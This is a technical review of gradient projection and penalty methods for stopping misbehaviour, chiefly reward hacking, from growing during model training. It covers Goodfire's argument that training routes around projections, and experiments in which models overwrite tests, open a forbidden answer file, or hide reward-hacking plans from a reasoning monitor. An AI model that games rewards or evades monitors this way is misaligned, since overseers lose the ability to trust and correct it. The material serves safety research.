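In the two-parameter example from the first section, a is 0.24 and λ_t is 1.5. PCGrad therefore steps in the same direction as a weighted sum with a penalty weight of 2.5/1.24, or about 2.

If the two gradients have equal lengths, a and λ_t both equal cos φ, and PCGrad's update is g_R − g_B multiplied by 1 + cos φ, which is a larger step in the direction of the plain sum. PCGrad changes the balance between two objectives only when their gradients differ in length, and the longer gradient then has a large advantage. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which concerns neural networks trained to satisfy physical equations, proves that with two losses PCGrad's dependence on the relative lengths is quadratic. If g_R is ten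 times as long as g_B, the immediate gain in R is a hundred times the immediate fall in B. The paper makes the dependence linear by rescaling the edited gradients to the same length before adding them.

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) works out a more extreme case, in which a model learns both from a reward and by imitating a teacher model. Projection shortens both gradients by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the reward gradient is 3,400 times as long as the teacher's, the teacher's share of the combined update is about 0.03 percent, even when the developer weights the two objectives equally. If the misbehaviour gradient were that much shorter than the reward gradient, PCGrad would keep B almost constant.

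When gradients are nearly orthogonal, PCGrad changes almost nothing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) used preference data to compare training methods on models that both interpret and generate images. The gradients for the two skills were nearly orthogonal, so PCGrad's update was almost identical to their plain sum. All the methods finished within 0.2 points of one another on CLIPScore, which measures how well a generated image matches its prompt.

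Papers on gradient surgery sometimes present it as a way to do without a penalty. *MCPDisCo* (2026) trains tool-using agents by projecting two components of the reward gradient against each other and applying a masking step, with the aim of shortening the agents' reasoning "without introducing an explicit length penalty". Kurin and colleagues' result implies that the projection still reweights the two components. The paper notes that the local geometry does not guarantee that real optimizer steps will bring steady improvement or that later gradients will stay compatible.

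### Tests against a plain sum

If projection only changes the weights, a developer should be able to match it by choosing good weights directly. Kurin and colleagues tested a stronger claim, that a plain sum, with every weight equal to one, is good enough. They compared it with PCGrad and four other methods that either edit each task's gradient or vary the weights during training. Several earlier papers had reported validation scores, which tend to be too high because researchers also use the validation data to choose settings. Kurin and colleagues chose their settings on validation data but measured performance on separate test data.

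The experiments used three image benchmarks: Multi-MNIST, where a network reads two overlapping digits; CelebA, where it recognises 40 attributes of faces; and Cityscapes, where it labels the parts of a street scene and estimates their depth. No method clearly beat the plain sum on any of them, since the confidence intervals overlapped. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data, because it computed a separate gradient for each attribute. On Cityscapes, which has only two tasks, it took about 30 percent longer. The same pattern appeared in simulated robot tasks trained by reinforcement learning.

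Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier papers found large gains because gradient surgery acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they removed the usual regularisation from the CelebA experiment, the plain sum began to overfit earlier than most of the specialised methods. Penalising large weights delayed the overfitting in much the same way, and stopping training sooner was enough for the plain sum to match the others. The plain sum also brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, which suggests that conflict between gradients wasn't preventing the network from learning the tasks.

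Another of their experiments weakens the case for paying attention to conflict at all. GradDrop, one of the methods they tested, randomly deletes gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. Deleting entries at random regardless of sign gave nearly the same results on CelebA.

Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings in which a plain sum does worse, and they offer regularisation as only a partial explanation. That explanation also matters less for safety projection, because a developer who projects is trying to prevent a specific behaviour and would gain little from learning that projection also reduces overfitting.

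### Tests against tuned weights

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty view more directly by comparing gradient surgery with a range of fixed weights. They trained translation models from English into both French and Chinese, keeping the models small so that the two languages would compete for capacity. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent, which has the same effect on average as varying the weight on French, and tried six learning rates for each share. The best of these 54 models traced a curve of possible trade-offs between the two languages.

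Every specialised method, including PCGrad, fell on that curve, so some fixed weighting could produce the same trade-off. Xin and colleagues then looked at the weights that PCGrad and three other methods had implicitly used during training. In most runs these weights barely changed, so the methods behaved much like a fixed weighted sum, even though they could have adjusted the weights at every step.

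The French and Romanian results count against the regularisation account. Romanian had only about 600,000 training examples, so overfitting was a real danger and a good regulariser should have helped. But a fixed weighting of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues attribute many of the published gains to poor tuning. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of such a grid changed the best result 6 to 7 times as much as changing the random seed did, measured in standard deviations. A new method can therefore seem to win only because its authors happened to try a better learning rate for it, and repeating the experiment with several seeds would not reveal the problem. Published error rates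 on CelebA range from about 8.7 to 10.0 percent for both the plain sum and PCGrad.

They also found that training a deeper network was a better use of the computing time. Calculating separate gradients for the two languages cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to about 5. For the same slowdown, they could train a network four times as deep with an ordinary weighted sum, which improved results on both languages.

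Kurin and colleagues' plain sum is a special case of this result, but later work suggests that equal weights aren't reliable. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared equal weights, ten specialised methods and the best of 20 sets of fixed weights on three vision benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage drop in performance relative to a separate network for each task, followed by the sum of the drops. The sum is useful for thinking about safety because it counts only the tasks that got worse. Lower is better for both measures, and a negative average is an improvement.

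| Benchmark | Equal weights | PCGrad | Best searched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes: average drop | 1.14 | 4.41 | −0.44 |
| NuScenes: drops only | 2.98 | 4.41 | 0.00 |
| CityScapes: average drop | 10.62 | 10.07 | −1.42 |
| CityScapes: drops only | 18.74 | 17.51 | 0.69 |
| NYUv2: average drop | 0.97 | −1.04 | −6.73 |
| NYUv2: drops only | 18.88 | 14.53 | 3.29 |

PCGrad did a little better than equal weights on two benchmarks and worse on the third, and the searched weights beat it by a wide margin on all three. They won even on the measure that counts only harm, which is the closest these tests come to measuring whether an objective stayed protected. The search gave the weighted sum 20 attempts at each benchmark, which somewhat inflates its results, but the 17-point gap on CityScapes is too large to attribute to luck in the search.

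Yang and colleagues also compared good and bad weights. Under good weights, the tasks' gradients had similar lengths, but the cosine between the gradients showed no clear relationship with performance. This fits the penalty view, since rescaling a loss changes the length of its gradient but not its direction.

The best practical argument for projection is that it avoids the many training runs needed to search for a good λ. One run on NuScenes, a driving dataset, took 156 hours, and few developers could afford 20 full runs of a large language model. AutoScale also offers a method that needs only one run, adjusting the weights to balance the gradients during the first fifth and then fixing them. Its best version performed nearly as well as the searched weights on all three benchmarks and better than PCGrad on each. But balanced gradients are a sensible target when every task matters equally,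 and they don't determine how much reward a developer should give up to avoid a misbehaviour.

### Conflict and generalisation

All gradient surgery assumes that conflict between gradients does lasting damage. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, measured how much damage it does. They trained each of three CIFAR-100 image-classification tasks alongside different sets of other tasks, so that the amount of conflict varied between runs.

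More conflict was associated with worse optimisation. The loss surface was sharper, the gradients from different examples agreed less, and early in training the model's predictions were more sensitive to small changes in its weights. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. Fish classification was most accurate when trained alongside the tasks that conflicted with it most.

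PCGrad's effects were just as hard to connect to accuracy. On the four CIFAR-100 tasks whose accuracy it changed noticeably, it flattened the loss surface and left the training loss higher, whether accuracy rose or fell. Mueller and colleagues confirmed that such methods can act like early stopping on some tasks, as Kurin and colleagues had proposed, but found little relation between this effect and which tasks improved.

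Three image tasks are a narrow basis for conclusions about reward hacking. Still, the result is a warning to developers who treat a low cosine between g_R and g_B during training as a sign of safety. The cosine describes the next step on the training data and, at least in these experiments, predicted very little about behaviour on new data.

### Recent tests on language models

Gradient surgery does better in newer experiments on language models. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, fine-tuned four models of four to eight billion parameters on 1,630 instructions and reasoning problems, translated so that each appeared in eight languages. They treated each language as a task. To save memory, they applied PCGrad and two related methods separately to blocks of the model's weights instead of to the whole gradient.

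All three methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four models. They also beat fine-tuning with equal numbers of examples from each language in every batch, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. PCGrad beat this stronger baseline by 0.8 to 1.8 points, averaged over four tests in the eight training languages. The methods also did better on five languages not in the training data. In a separate experiment on translation into English, the best method on each model beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points.

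These results are the best recent evidence against the penalty view because the gains appear on every model, but some of the gains are small. Changing only the block size moved the average score by up to 1.3 points, although every block size still beat the equal-weight baseline by at least 0.8. A larger problem is that Hoang and colleagues compared the methods with equal weights, which both Xin's Romanian experiment and Yang's vision benchmarks show can be far from the best fixed weights. Comparing surgery with a range of fixed weights, with the learning rate tuned for each, would show whether it can produce gains that fixed weights can't.

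Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also report an advantage in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They trained Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method that looks for a step near the weighted average gradient that also helps the worst-served objective. It achieved better trade-offs than existing multi-objective alignment methods in both summarisation and safety training. The developer supplies the weights, and the method provably converges to points that respect them. Because the developer chooses the weight on safety, this view's main objection to projection doesn't apply. The results therefore support combining gradient surgery with chosen weights, and are weaker evidence about projection used in place of them.

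A fixed weighting is sometimes enough to make gradient conflict disappear. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute*, trained video models to reproduce a particular subject while still producing natural motion. They drew 80 percent of the updates from images of subjects and 20 percent from ordinary videos, with no gradient surgery. The cosine between the two gradients soon fell to nearly zero and stayed there, while the lengths of both gradients stayed far from zero. They rejected surgery because of the extra compute it requires and did not test it, but it would have had little conflict left to remove. Reward and misbehaviour are less likely to separate this way, because the same responses raise both scores as long as cheating earns reward.

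### What a fixed weight cannot do

Defenders of projection can accept the identity and still deny that a fixed penalty would do the same job. One reason is that a weighted sum can't reach points where the Pareto front curves inward, as the first section explained. Suppose a model can end up in one of three states, all Pareto optimal. State X earns a reward of 50 and never misbehaves, state Y earns 60 and misbehaves 10 percent of the time, and state Z earns 90 and misbehaves 20 percent of the time. If λ is the penalty per percentage point of misbehaviour, Y beats X only when λ is below 1 and beats Z only when λ is above 3. No λ meets both conditions, so no fixed penalty selects Y, but maximising reward with misbehaviour capped at 10 percent does.

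Chen, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *SIMS*, use this objection to argue for other ways of scalarising. Some alternatives minimise the worst of the weighted losses instead of their sum and can reach inward-curving sections of the front. Their own method uses the logarithms of the losses, so changing a loss's units doesn't change the result. On three vision benchmarks, equal weights gave the worst overall result of the scalarisation methods they tested. They did not compare against tuned weights, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the front's shape from that of badly scaled losses. In Xin and colleagues' translation experiments, fixed weights reached every trade-off that the specialised methods found.

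The objection is weaker still in reinforcement learning, because R and B are averages over a model's responses. A model that responds as in state X half the time and as in state Z the other half earns 70 and misbehaves 10 percent of the time, which is better than Y. Mixing fills in any inward curve, provided the network can represent the mixture and training can find it. However, at λ = 2, X, Z and every mixture of them score exactly 50, so the penalty does not steer training towards 10 percent. A slightly lower λ favours Z and a slightly higher one favours X. Adding a KL penalty breaks these ties and lets misbehaviour change gradually with λ.

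A stronger objection is that the weight a model needs can change during training. In the coding example, λ_t is 0.7 when honest attempts pass 30 percent of the time and 0.1 when they pass 90 percent of the time. A fixed weight of 1 would be enough throughout, because a cheat can never earn more than one point above an honest attempt. But if the reward is a game score, a model might discover halfway through training that a glitch is worth thousands of points. A fixed penalty chosen before anyone knew about the glitch could be far too small, whereas λ_t would rise as soon as the detector flagged the model's use of it. The nearly constant weights in Xin and colleagues' runs are weak evidence that a fixed weight would be enough in such a case, since translating into French and Chinese involves no similar sudden discoveries.

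Defenders can also repeat the first section's point that most multi-task papers rank methods by average performance, while a safety developer wants to protect one particular objective. The supervised evidence partly covers this case. Xin and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, so their result holds for a researcher who wants the best French translation at a given quality of Chinese. Tuned weights also did better in Yang and colleagues' count of drops alone. But these researchers all tested PCGrad rather than one-sided projection. The developer also has to train the model to find out what level of misbehaviour a fixed λ produces.

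## The view that training will find a way around the projection

Critics of projection argue that as long as the data or the reward favours a behaviour, training will produce it through whatever parts of the model the projection leaves free. They therefore doubt an assumption shared by the optimistic view and the penalty view, that a misbehaviour keeps growing along the direction the developer measured.

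### Maths in pirate speech

Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire, argued in the company's February 2026 essay that training will find a way around a projection that removes unwanted directions from the gradient. Suppose a developer trains a model on text that works through basic maths in pirate speech, and the model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. The developer then finds the autoencoder directions labelled as pirate speech and projects them out of the gradient. According to McGrath, this fails because "the model routes around the projection".

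In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath explained that computations supporting pirate speech exist all over the model, so if the developer removes the pirate component halfway through the model, later layers learn the style instead. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, added that the next training example brings the same pressure back. They call this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer. The essay states the failure as fact and gives no experiment.

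The essay's argument is about a *predetermined* direction, such as an autoencoder feature. A projection that recomputes g_B at every step is harder to evade, because g_B has a coordinate for every weight in the model. If changes to later layers could raise the detected misbehaviour, g_B would include those layers, and the projected update would still leave B unchanged to first order. Apart from curvature effects, training could then get around the projection only through misbehaviour that the detector does not score.

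### A gradient in three parts

Suppose the reward gradient has three perpendicular components: 1 unit towards legitimate skill, 3 towards misbehaviour that the monitor catches, and 2 towards misbehaviour that it misses. Projection removes the second component and leaves (1, 0, 2). The table also shows both updates rescaled to a length of one.

| Update | Legitimate skill | Measured misbehaviour | Unmeasured misbehaviour |
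|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Task gradient, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Projected update | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Projected update, rescaled | 0.45 | 0 | 0.89 |

When the projected step is rescaled to its original length, the unmeasured part grows from 0.53 to 0.89 of the step and the legitimate part from 0.27 to 0.45, while the monitor shows no change. Without the rescaling, projection changes the size of neither part. With or without projection, the model gains two units of unmeasured misbehaviour for each unit of skill, so a developer who stops training at a given level of skill gets the same amount of unmeasured misbehaviour either way. A developer who trains for a fixed number of equal-length steps gets 67 percent more of both with projection.

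The example also assumes that the components are separate. Two ways of cheating may share some mechanisms. If the measured and unmeasured directions had a cosine of 0.5, with the same three amounts, projection would cut the growth of the unmeasured misbehaviour from 3.5 to 1.5. They may also compete, because a response that cheats in one way has no need to cheat in the other. At a cosine of −0.5, projection would triple the growth, from 0.5 to 1.5. The last case is closest to what McGrath describes, where blocking one behaviour speeds up its substitute.

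Something similar can happen over a whole training run even if the directions are perpendicular. Under plain training, the measured cheat may soon earn full reward on every problem. Every response in a GRPO group then gets the same score, so the gradient vanishes and the model stops learning anything else. Projection keeps that cheat rare, so the model can still gain reward in other ways. Honest skill and the unmeasured cheat can then both keep growing, and whichever is easier to learn will probably grow faster.

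### Later tests of the claim

McGrath later co-authored an experiment that comes close to testing the pirate example. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 4,681 examples, using malicious responses to teach the model an "evil" persona. They defined an evil direction as the difference between the model's average activations on evil and non-evil responses, and edited the gradient along this direction at the output of each of the 28 layers. Another model then scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for evilness and coherence.

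| Edit to the gradient | Evilness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.4 |
| Evil component removed | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Random component removed | 90.2 | 89.1 |
| Evil component reversed wherever it strengthened the trait | 0.5 | 81.8 |

Removing the component had no measurable effect. This supports McGrath's conclusion better than it supports the explanation from the interview, because the edit covered every layer, leaving no later layer unprojected. The failure also appeared quickly, within an epoch of only 147 steps. The projection may have removed too little, since the average cosine between the descent direction and the evil direction at layer 20 was only about 0.01 before training. Activations can also move along a direction even when the gradient has no component along it, because changing one layer alters the input to later layers.

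Reversing the component means subtracting it twice, which is α = 2 in the previous section's notation. This worked for one epoch, which suggests that pushing against the trait can succeed where a neutral projection fails. But when Grant and colleagues continued the reversal for three epochs, the model's activations drifted extremely far along the direction and its coherence fell to zero.

A mechanism for rerouting appears in later Goodfire work by Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They analysed a two-layer linear model in which an encoder W turns the input into activations and an output layer v reads them. One input feature, s, is useful for the task but unwanted. They deleted its direction u from the activations while the model ran, and went on training. If e is the model's error and P = I − uuᵀ is the projection, the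 column of W that encodes s changes at the rate

dW_s/dt = −E[e s] P v

The old encoding along u stays frozen, while a new one grows along P v, the part of the activation space that the output layer already reads. The new encoding starts growing immediately and continues as long as the error correlates with s, that is, as long as using the feature would improve performance.

Fel and colleagues projected activations, but projecting the encoder's updates gives an equation of the same form. If the output layer's weights stay fixed at 0.6 on the blocked direction and 0.8 on another, the model's reliance on the unwanted feature still grows at 64 percent of its original speed.

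Measuring the direction again during training did not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues recomputed the projection at regular intervals while training a small nonlinear network. When they did so at least every ten steps, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) found almost no trace of the feature. Yet the network's accuracy was 0.80, when the best it could have achieved without the feature was 0.652. It had learned to encode the feature through products with other features, which a linear projection does not remove. This was a single run of a toy network, but it shows that a projection can look completely successful when tested with the same tool that defines it.

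Another result in the same paper is evidence against treating "will eventually fail" as a law. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo-3-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which normally makes it more sycophantic, but added a penalty on how strongly its preferences relied on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its starting level and the model kept most of its gains from training, even when they never updated the direction. Unlike projection, the penalty gets stronger as the reliance grows, so the result shows only that a fixed direction can remain useful for a full training run.

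The equation also suggests that the speed of rerouting depends on how much the unwanted feature could still improve performance. In reinforcement learning, rerouting should therefore be slow when a model already earns nearly full reward honestly, and faster when it faces problems it cannot solve, because a new way of cheating could then add much more reward.

### Changing what training rewards

Goodfire's preferred alternative is to remove the incentive to learn the behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain the idea using the policy that maximises reward r under a KL penalty of strength β:

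π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model before training, x the prompt and y the response. If part of the reward r comes from an unwanted concept, the best policy expresses that concept, and blocking a direction does not change which policy is best. Subtracting a score for the concept from the reward does change it, and Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept. They treat filtering the data, steering the model's activations during training, and inoculation prompting as versions of the same method.

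Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and drops it when people use the model. If the prompt permits reward hacking, a response that hacks the reward is what one would expect from the prompt, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. In Grant and colleagues' one-epoch runs, inoculation reduced evilness from 90.0 to 1.2. Adding the evil direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights did not have to supply it, reduced evilness to 23.6. But in their main three-epoch runs, inoculation with the same three prompts left evilness at 31.6, and the two methods protected the model about equally well.

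How well inoculation works depends heavily on the choice of prompt. On a 14-billion-parameter model, one strong prompt reduced evilness from 92.6 to 0.9, but a mixture of ten prompts reduced it only to 64.1. Inoculation also did little for models that had already learned the trait.

A developer can also control where the model stores what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes gradient routing, which restricts the updates for a chosen concept to designated weights. The model still learns the concept, and routing alone does not make it safer, but the developer can later switch off those weights.

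Fel and colleagues tested reward changes on reward hacking by using GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a hidden target, which was stored in a forbidden file. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. When they subtracted a probe's score for the forbidden behaviour from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the attempts that opened the file, a form of data filtering, worked in only one run out of three.

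The puzzle favoured this method because it could be solved honestly for full reward, as the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Fel and colleagues also did not compare the method with gradient projection. Subtracting a detector's score is an ordinary penalty on B, and a penalty that exactly cancels the measured part of the three-part gradient leaves (1, 0, 2), just as projection does. The method does have an advantage over projections that block a single activation direction, because it acts on every route to the detected behaviour. But when the detector misses misbehaviour, the method offers no more protection than projecting against g_B. Inoculation might do better in that case, since a prompt can permit reward hacking in general without listing its forms.

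### Whether choosing gradient components escapes the problem

Goodfire's longer-term plan is to break each gradient into labelled components and have a language model choose which ones to learn from. The essay started an online argument among people who work on AI safety over whether this amounts to training a model against its own detector. The usual example is an OpenAI experiment, which The Cognitive Revolution's host raised with McGrath and Balsam. The experiment penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to hack the reward. Hacking fell at first, then returned without the plans appearing in the reasoning. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

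The best defence of Goodfire's plan is that choosing components determines what each example teaches and gives the model no reward for evading a detector. A penalty on detected bad thoughts intervenes later, and lets the model earn reward by having the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Some defenders add that training on internal states can be robust in principle. Human compassion seems to respond to what a person believes about a distant friend's suffering, which is an internal state, and it doesn't generally wear off with age.

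Opponents reply that choosing components would help only if the developer could identify and correctly interpret all of them. Nobody can, so the training pressure moves into components that are unlabelled or mislabelled. This is essentially McGrath's objection to projection, applied to the proposed replacement. In the three-part example, a developer who rejects the labelled 3 still trains on the unlabelled 2. The opponents have the stronger case against any method that only deletes components. McGrath says that better selection algorithms exist, but the essay does not specify one, so the defence relies on methods that outsiders cannot examine in the essay.

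The evidence on detectors is more encouraging for Goodfire. In the number-puzzle experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when Fel and colleagues let gradients flow through its score, which trains the activations directly to lower that score. When the score only changed the reward, accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly trained probe reached at least 0.97 in every case. McGrath reported a similar result from *Features as Rewards*, a study of hallucinations that Goodfire published in February 2026. The study ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and the team never saw training make the probe unreliable, although too much training made the model incoherent.

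These experiments used detectors to set rewards, so they don't test selecting gradient components. Goodfire suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training and using them only to check the finished model. However, according to the essay, the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent such a check could be. In the interview, McGrath and Balsam advised against using these techniques on frontier models for now.

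## Where projected training stops and what the task loses

Developers deploy the final model, but the optimistic case for projection is based on what the task loses in a single step. We can work out where training ends by assuming exact gradients, very small steps and a detector that misses nothing. These assumptions all favour projection, so better measurement would not remove the losses that appear under them.

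### Why misbehaviour never rises

When steps are very small, training traces a smooth path through weight space. Along this path, R changes at the rate g_R · g′ and B at the rate g_B · g′. For one-sided projection these rates are

dR/dt = ‖g′‖²

dB/dt = 0  if g_R · g_B > 0

dB/dt = g_R · g_B ≤ 0  otherwise

Reward therefore keeps rising until the update shrinks to zero. Misbehaviour stays constant while the gradients conflict and can fall when they don't. Once it has fallen, projection keeps it from rising again.

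If reward has an upper limit, the updates must eventually become short, because the total of ‖g′‖² over the run can't exceed the reward still available. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if each update is a weighted average of the objectives' gradients and conflicts with none of them, training approaches Pareto stationarity at a rate of 1/√t after t steps, which is in general the best possible rate. The one-sided update meets both conditions once divided by 1 + λ_t, where λ_t is the penalty weight implicit in the projection.

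A straight step of finite length along a curved contour of B ends slightly off the contour. If L is the largest curvature of B and the step size η is small, B can rise over a whole run by at most about ηL/2 times the total reward gain. Halving the step size halves this drift. Projection has no term that pushes B back down, so any drift tends to stay.

### Two ways to stop

The projected update is zero exactly when g_R = λg_B for some λ ≥ 0, which includes the case g_R = 0. Every such point is Pareto stationary for R and minus B, with w = 1/(1 + λ) in the definition from the first section.

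In the second situation, reward could still rise, but every small step that raises it also raises B. The cosine between g_R and g_B is then exactly 1, so projection removes the entire task gradient. This can happen even if the cosine was 0.05 when training began. As the model learns whatever it can without changing B, the part of the task gradient that doesn't conflict with the constraint shrinks until only the conflicting part remains. If cosines are small early in training, projection will probably slow early progress only a little, but small early cosines don't limit how much reward the finished model gives up.

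In constrained optimisation, g_R = λg_B is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) condition, which the best policy at a given limit on B must normally satisfy. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) describes the classical method for reaching such points, the projected gradient flow. It follows the plain gradient inside the permitted region and, at the boundary, the steepest direction that stays inside. One-sided projection uses the current value of B as its limit, so it behaves as if the model were always at the boundary.

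A developer could instead choose a limit b and let B move freely beneath it. *Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) analyses a method of this kind, the safe gradient flow. At each moment it takes the update v closest to the task gradient that satisfies

g_B · v ≤ α(b − B)

where α is a positive constant. Below the limit, B may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches b. Above the limit, the right-hand side is negative, so B has to fall. The paper proves that the flow stops only at KKT points, never leaves the permitted region once inside, and returns to it from nearby points outside. The proofs need a technical condition, which for a single limit means that g_B is not zero at the boundary. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) proves similar results for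 a version designed for reinforcement learning. One-sided projection never lets B rise above its starting value either. It also stops only at KKT points, but for a limit equal to the value of B at the end of training, which may be below the starting value. Unlike the safe gradient flow, it never forces misbehaviour down to a chosen limit.

### Misbehaviour at full reward

In the coding example from earlier sections, 10 of every 100 responses overwrite the tests, 27 pass honestly and 63 fail. Suppose the model can learn to solve every problem. Projection holds cheating at 10 percent while honest passes grow from 27 to 90 percent. Every response then earns full reward, so g_R is zero and training stops with 10 percent of responses still overwriting the tests.

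A model that solved all the problems without cheating would earn the same reward, so this stopping point is Pareto stationary but not Pareto optimal. A penalty of any positive weight would keep reducing the cheating without lowering the reward.

Now suppose that honest attempts can never pass more than half the time. Projected training ends with 10 cheats, 45 honest passes and 45 failures, for an average reward of 0.55. Plain training would end with a model that always cheats and gets an average reward of 1. Projection therefore lowers the average reward by 0.45, but the model would have earned that extra reward by cheating. The loss matters only to the extent that the forgone reward reflects something the developer wanted.

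Projected training can stop at a poor trade-off even in a simple problem. Quinton and Rey (2024) point out in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* that a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal, even when every loss is convex. For example, let the reward be R = −x²/2 and the misbehaviour be B = y²/2, and start at x = 1, y = 1. The task gradient has no y component, so one-sided projection moves the model to (0, 1) and stops there, with B at 0.5. The point (0, 0) has the same reward and no misbehaviour.

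### A worked example

A model with two parameters can show the whole path of a projected run. Let

R = −((x − 2)² + (y − 1)²)/2

B = x + y²/2

and start at (0, 0), where R is −2.50 and B is 0. B can be negative here because it measures misbehaviour relative to the starting model. Without any constraint, training would reach (2, 1), where R has its maximum of 0 and B is 2.5.

The gradients are g_R = (2 − x, 1 − y) and g_B = (1, y). They conflict from the start, so projection keeps the model on the curve where B = 0, or x = −y²/2. The direction of g_B changes along this curve, so the calculation recomputes it throughout. The table shows the model at increasing values of y. The third column gives the share of the plain gradient's immediate reward gain that remains after projection.

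| y | R | Share of gain kept | Implicit penalty weight λ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.500 | 20% | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | −2.415 | 10% | 2.07 |
| 0.2 | −2.360 | 3% | 2.10 |
| 0.3 | −2.336 | 0.1% | 2.07 |
| 0.327 | −2.335 | 0% | 2.05 |

The path ends where g_R = λg_B and B = 0. The first condition gives x = 2 − λ and y = 1/(1 + λ), and the second then reduces to y³/2 + 3y = 1. The solution is y ≈ 0.327 and x ≈ −0.054, with R ≈ −2.33 and λ ≈ 2.05.

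Projected training gained only 0.165 of the 2.5 units of reward that plain training would have gained, or about 7 percent. The first step kept 20 percent. If B were linear, the whole run would also have kept 20 percent, because R here is a perfectly round hill. But B curves upwards in y, so every increase in y forces the model to move x further from its best value. The share of reward lost in one step can therefore be a poor guide to the share lost over a whole run, even in a problem this simple.

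The final λ, about 2.05, is the reward gained per unit of extra misbehaviour if B were allowed to rise slightly from the stopping point. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1, for instance, would increase the best achievable reward by 0.20. Training on R − 2.05B from the beginning would lead to the same stopping point, because it is that objective's only maximum. If mixtures of responses tie at the implied weight, as in the earlier example with three states, training on the weighted objective may lead to a different point.

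With a step size of 0.1 instead of tiny steps, B would end about 0.01 above zero.

### What the starting point decides

The exchange rate of 2.05 in this example followed from the value of B at the start of training, rather than from a choice by the developer. The table shows where one-sided projection ends from four starting points.

| Start | B at start | End | B at end | R at end | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
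| (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.05, 0.33) | 0 | −2.33 | 2.05 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.89, 0.47) | 1 | −0.76 | 1.11 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (1.70, 0.77) | 2 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| (3, 1) | 3.5 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

All four end points are Pareto optimal, but they imply very different judgements about how bad the misbehaviour is. A developer who would give up one unit of reward to avoid one unit of misbehaviour should prefer the point (1, 0.5), where B is 1.125. By that standard, projection from (0, 0) is much too strict and projection from (3, 1) is much too lax. In the last run, B falls by a full unit because the task gradient happens to point away from the misbehaviour, and it stops falling when there is no more reward to gain.

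This helps a developer whose starting model already behaves well and who wants to keep it that way, almost regardless of how much task performance is lost. Projection is a reasonable way to express that goal. A developer whose starting model already misbehaves would need to reduce B first, or add a term that reduces it during training.

### What the multi-task theorems guarantee

Researchers have proved where several multi-task methods stop, and the proofs also apply to R and minus B when the gradients are exact. The oldest method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), steps along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. With two conflicting objectives, this step improves both by the same amount to first order. MGDA stops at any Pareto stationary point, because the shortest average there is zero.

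Quinton and Rey note that MGDA's shortest average is zero whenever any single gradient is zero. If a model never misbehaves and g_B is zero, MGDA stops training it on the task. One-sided projection would leave the task gradient unchanged.

For PCGrad with two tasks, Yu and colleagues assume convex losses, a total gradient that doesn't change too abruptly, and a small enough step. They prove that training converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two loss gradients are exactly opposed. In their proof, each step under conflict reduces the summed loss by at least

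½ t (1 − cos²φ) ‖g‖²

where t is the step size, φ is the angle between the two loss gradients and g is their sum. The factor 1 − cos²φ vanishes as the gradients become opposed, so PCGrad can stall while the summed loss is still well above its minimum.

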